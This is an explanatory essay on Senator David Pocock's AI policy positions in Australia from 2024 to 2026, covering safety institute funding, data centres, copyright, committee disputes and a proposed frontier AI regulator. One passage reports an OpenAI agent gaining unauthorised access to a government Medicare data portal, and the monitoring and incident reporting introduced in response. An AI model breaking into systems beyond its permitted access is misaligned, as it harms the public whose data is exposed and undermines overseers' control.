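Pocock came to AI as a member of the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which the Senate created in March 2024 to examine how the spread of AI would affect Australia. Its final report, in November, made 13 recommendations. The committee wanted a law to govern AI and wanted to class general-purpose tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta as "high-risk", according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*. Coalition senators worried that extra rules would hold back business productivity.

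In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) made the opposite complaint. He backed all of the chair's recommendations but thought some should "go further, faster". He also criticised Google, Meta and Amazon for evasive testimony, which he thought showed why AI companies should have to disclose what they train their models on. He added four recommendations of his own.

Pocock wanted the government to introduce a law in the next sitting period that would set mandatory guardrails, meaning binding safety duties for AI in high-risk settings. The government had published a voluntary standard in September and finished consulting on the binding version in early October. Parliament was entering its last sitting week of the year, and an election was due within months.

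He also wanted a ban on AI in "electoral matter", the legal term for communications meant to influence votes. The evidence for this came from Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner. Pocock and the Greens senator David Shoebridge had questioned him about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Rogers told them that deepfakes in elections were "absolutely happening at an accelerated rate" around the world, and that Australian law gave him little power over them. The law requires a political advertisement to name whoever authorised it, but does not generally regulate what the advertisement claims, so a properly authorised deepfake could be legal. That is a good argument for a rule on deepfakes, but Pocock's ban went much further and, read literally, would stop a candidate from using a chatbot to tidy up a leaflet.

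The third request was for money in the next federal budget for a national AI safety centre. Pocock cited Greg Sadler, who runs the Good Ancestors Project, a charity that works on AI safety policy. Sadler pointed out that the existing National AI Centre's job of promoting AI could conflict with policing its dangers. He proposed a separate institute, modelled on Britain's, to study the risks of the most capable systems. Sadler was also the spokesperson for a campaign to create such an institute. The campaign's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, describes Pocock's reaction at the August 2024 hearing. Pocock was concerned that the industry minister, Ed Husic, kept creating temporary expert groups instead of a lasting body. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, he said, "That seems very doable to me".

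Finally, Pocock asked for a bill to strengthen copyright and clarify how it applies to generative AI, along with funding for enforcement and a public register of copyright works. Most of these proposals came from groups representing creators. The Music Council of Australia had proposed the register, and the recording industry's association had asked for tougher enforcement.

The Australian Government (2026) took 16 months to respond. It grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting them one by one, so the table matches each of Pocock's requests with the closest part of the response.

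| Pocock's request, November 2024 | Government's position, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period | Existing laws remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks |
| A ban on AI in electoral matter before the 2025 election | A 2024 bill would have required labels on altered material; any further change must wait for a review of the election |
| Funding for a national AI safety centre in the next budget | An AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years |
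| A copyright bill, a register and more enforcement | No new exception for AI training; talks on licensing and a possible small claims forum |

Of the four, Pocock clearly got only the safety body. On elections, the government cited an official taskforce's finding that AI had not interfered with the running of the 2025 vote and was unlikely to have damaged trust in the result. The finding counts against the most alarming predictions, although a deepfake can mislead voters without doing either.

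### A safety institute on a small budget

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a year after Pocock's recommendation. Tim Ayres, by then the industry minister, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, described it as the government's "hub of AI safety expertise" in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute would test new models, advise on changes to the law and work with similar bodies overseas. They also promised that it would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, but the April 2026 response stated that the institute "will not be a regulator".

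The institute replaced an advisory body announced in 2024 that was meant to help develop the mandatory guardrails. Pocock's third recommendation therefore advanced while his first stalled.

Pocock brought up the institute's budget at Senate estimates in 2026. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that the institute had $29.9 million over four years, with only $3.5 million for the first year. Britain's institute had $120 million a year, and Canada's had $50 million over five years. Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced the appointment of Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, to a senior post at the Australian institute. He told the hearing that the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

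The comparison with Britain is stronger than the one with Canada. Australia spends an average of about $7.5 million a year on its institute, so Britain spends 16 times as much with about two and a half times the population. Canada spends about $10 million a year, slightly less per person than Australia.

Ayres told the hearing that the institute was one part of a wider national plan and that its investment was "substantial". He said it sat inside his department, just as the British and Canadian institutes sat inside government departments, and was still recruiting. "This capability will evolve over time," he said. His reply addresses doubts about the institute's structure better than doubts about its funding. Testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and $3.5 million seems unlikely to buy much of either.

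### From gas to data centres

Before the May 2026 budget, Pocock led calls for a 25 per cent tax on gas exports. He then turned to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. In *Senator questions benefits of AI data centre hub boom*, Tan reported Pocock's argument that Australians deserve a fair return if multinational companies use the country's land, energy, water and infrastructure. He had said much the same about gas. AI was now connected to subjects he had campaigned on for years, including energy, emissions and what foreign companies pay for Australian resources.

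Copyright became part of the same dispute. In its April response the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let companies copy works for automated analysis without the owners' permission. By July, AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars' worth of data centres and seeking an exemption to train on Australian work. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Labor was divided. Two days after that article appeared, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). But Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that Labor was considering allowing training on local content.

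### The breach and the marked-up letter

Parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. Its chair was Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the House, and its co-chair was Jonno Duniam, a Liberal senator. According to a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp, the public had only until 14 September to make submissions on 14 terms of reference. The petition suggested that the two big parties had probably decided the findings already. It also described Kate Chaney, a member of the House, as the committee's only independent. If that was right, Pocock was probably a participating member, without a vote.

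Weeks after the committee began work, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software and often the internet. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that this one had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal connected with the public health insurance scheme. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to the committee. He said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model went online in a way it shouldn't, and that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

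On the night of 12 October, before its final report, the committee sent Albanese a letter with more than six pages of early recommendations, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. The committee proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give the security agencies early access to those models. The committee also called for an immediate check on how government data is protected, a review of copyright settings and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

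Pocock objected that the prime minister's office had seen a copy of the letter and returned it with notes before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that AAP saw the marked-up version, in which a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said this showed that the adviser had "pre-vetted" the recommendations and that the chair had had no time to consider changes. He feared that the committee was serving "a political purpose" instead of scrutinising the government.

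Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter, although not all of them agreed with the overall approach, and described the work as "getting above politics". Neither was reported as disputing that the adviser had marked up the draft. The notes show that the letter's recipient had a chance to shape it before it officially arrived, and a committee member could fairly object to that. They don't show that the committee changed any recommendation as a result. Duniam's role also makes outright government control less likely, since an opposition senator had little reason to let Labor's office write his recommendations.

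### The government proposes a regulator

On 10 November, two weeks before the committee reported, Albanese announced that the government would legislate for a new AI regulator. Companies that develop frontier AI and operate in Australia would have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place from development to deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties on those that did not comply, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White adds that companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security arrangements.

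The government also released the findings of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, after the Medicare breach, and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was that it consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Another raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Although the review recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting, the announcement promised it.

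In April the government had been relying on existing laws and an institute without enforcement powers. Its new position was much closer to the binding rules Pocock had asked for in 2024. But the guardrails dealt with how anyone uses AI in a high-risk setting, while the proposed regulator would oversee the companies that build the most powerful models. An employer using an ordinary AI system to reject job applicants could be subject to the guardrails but not to the regulator.

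### The majority's bargain

The joint committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Among them, Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, the regulator Albanese had just announced, measures to help small businesses adopt the technology, and encouraging employers to consult workers before bringing in AI tools.

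The report centred on support for data centres and for training frontier models, the most capable AI models, in Australia. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the majority wanted conditions on companies that train models in Australia and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. National standards would govern the effects of data centres on energy, water and local communities.

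The case for this is partly economic. In its April response, the government argued that local data centres keep jobs, intellectual property and innovation in the country and can support Australian-made models. It put investment in 2024 at US$6.7 billion, the second highest in the world. The case is also about control. Duniam had warned in October that Australia had limited time if it wanted to pursue AI on its own terms rather than those of big technology companies or foreign powers. A country that hosts the training of a powerful model can demand early access for its security agencies, or a share of the computing power, which gives it more to bargain with than a country that only buys the finished product.

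This works only if the companies want to be in Australia badly enough to accept the conditions. Australia offers land, sunshine and a stable government, but so do other countries. That July, companies used the same leverage on Australia by linking their investment to copyright.

On copyright, the majority said that companies should pay Australian creators for using their work to train AI. It recommended a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that refused. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the music industry still opposed any change.

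### Pocock's dissent

Pocock responded with a 69-page dissenting report. Its main demands appear in CPA's *Pocock* (2026), a Communist Party of Australia newspaper article consisting largely of Pocock's own statements. He accused Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies' interests ahead of Australians' and of relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'". He thought the committee's recommendations on the issues that worried people most were too weak or missing.

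Pocock wanted a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules were in force. The rules would ban gas as a main source of power and minimise the use of diesel backup generators. Operators could no longer claim the fuel tax credit, a refund of fuel duty, on that diesel. They would have to add renewable energy to the grid without manipulating the calculation, consult local people properly and leave local councils a say in decisions. Transitional arrangements would extend the rules to data centres that companies were already building or running. The government's planned national standards would not apply to existing projects, according to The Point, citing the ABC. Pocock's approach would cover the large data centres already under way, but it would also change the rules for companies that had already invested.

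On copyright, Pocock wanted the government to leave the law alone, enforce it and help creators and companies reach licensing deals. Any later change would need full public consultation, economic modelling and the consent of most rights holders. "Australia must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands," he said. In 2024 he had urgently wanted a bill to amend the Copyright Act, but its purpose was to strengthen protection, so the two positions are broadly consistent. In its October letter, the committee had pointed out that companies train models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. Leaving the law alone wouldn't fix this, and enforcing it at home may do little about copying abroad. The majority's payment scheme tries to solve the problem, but whether it can do so without taking away creators' right to refuse depends on details the government has yet to settle.

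Pocock's objection to frontier training was conditional. He said it would be "totally negligent" to encourage it by selling out creatives and without appropriate safeguards. In the statements CPA quotes, he was much more specific about power, water and copyright than about what those safeguards should be or the danger of people losing control of an AI system.

Some of his economic claims also need more support than the quoted statements provide. He said that Australians were "already losing their jobs to AI" and that data centre construction was adding to inflation, interest rates and the cost of building homes. The government's April response was calmer about jobs, citing an official study that found only 4 per cent of workers in occupations highly exposed to automation and projected that the largest effects were at least a decade away. That study was based on the abilities of GPT-4, released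 in 2023, so it is poor evidence about what AI will do to jobs now.

### Would the levy raise $500 million?

Pocock had proposed a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue in October, before the committee reported, and he repeated it in the dissent. He told The Point that it could raise $500 million a year, about what the Housing Australia Future Fund spends annually on new social and affordable housing. The sum implies a particular amount of taxable revenue:

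$500 million ÷ 0.05 = $10 billion a year

Whether Australian data centres earn that much depends on what counts as revenue. Many operators own a building and rent space to a cloud company, which sells computing services to its customers. A levy on rent alone would have a much smaller base than one that included those services. Taxing both could mean taxing the same computing twice. The US$6.7 billion (roughly A$10 billion) invested in 2024 does not confirm the estimate, because it is spending on data centres rather than revenue from them.

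Frontier training is even harder to tax this way. An AI company that trains a model in its own data centre may have no customers there, and so no data centre revenue to tax, however much power and water it uses. Unless the law assigned a value to the computing, the levy would miss some of the projects Pocock is most worried about. The levy could also fall partly on Australians, because operators would try to pass the cost on to the businesses and public agencies that rent their capacity.

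A levy on revenue is usually harder to avoid than an ordinary company tax, because multinationals can often shift profits to countries with lower taxes but can't as easily hide what customers pay. The $500 million is plausible if the levy covers cloud services and the industry keeps growing, but it looks optimistic if the levy covers only rents. Pocock's proposed pause on approvals would slow the growth of taxable revenue in either case.
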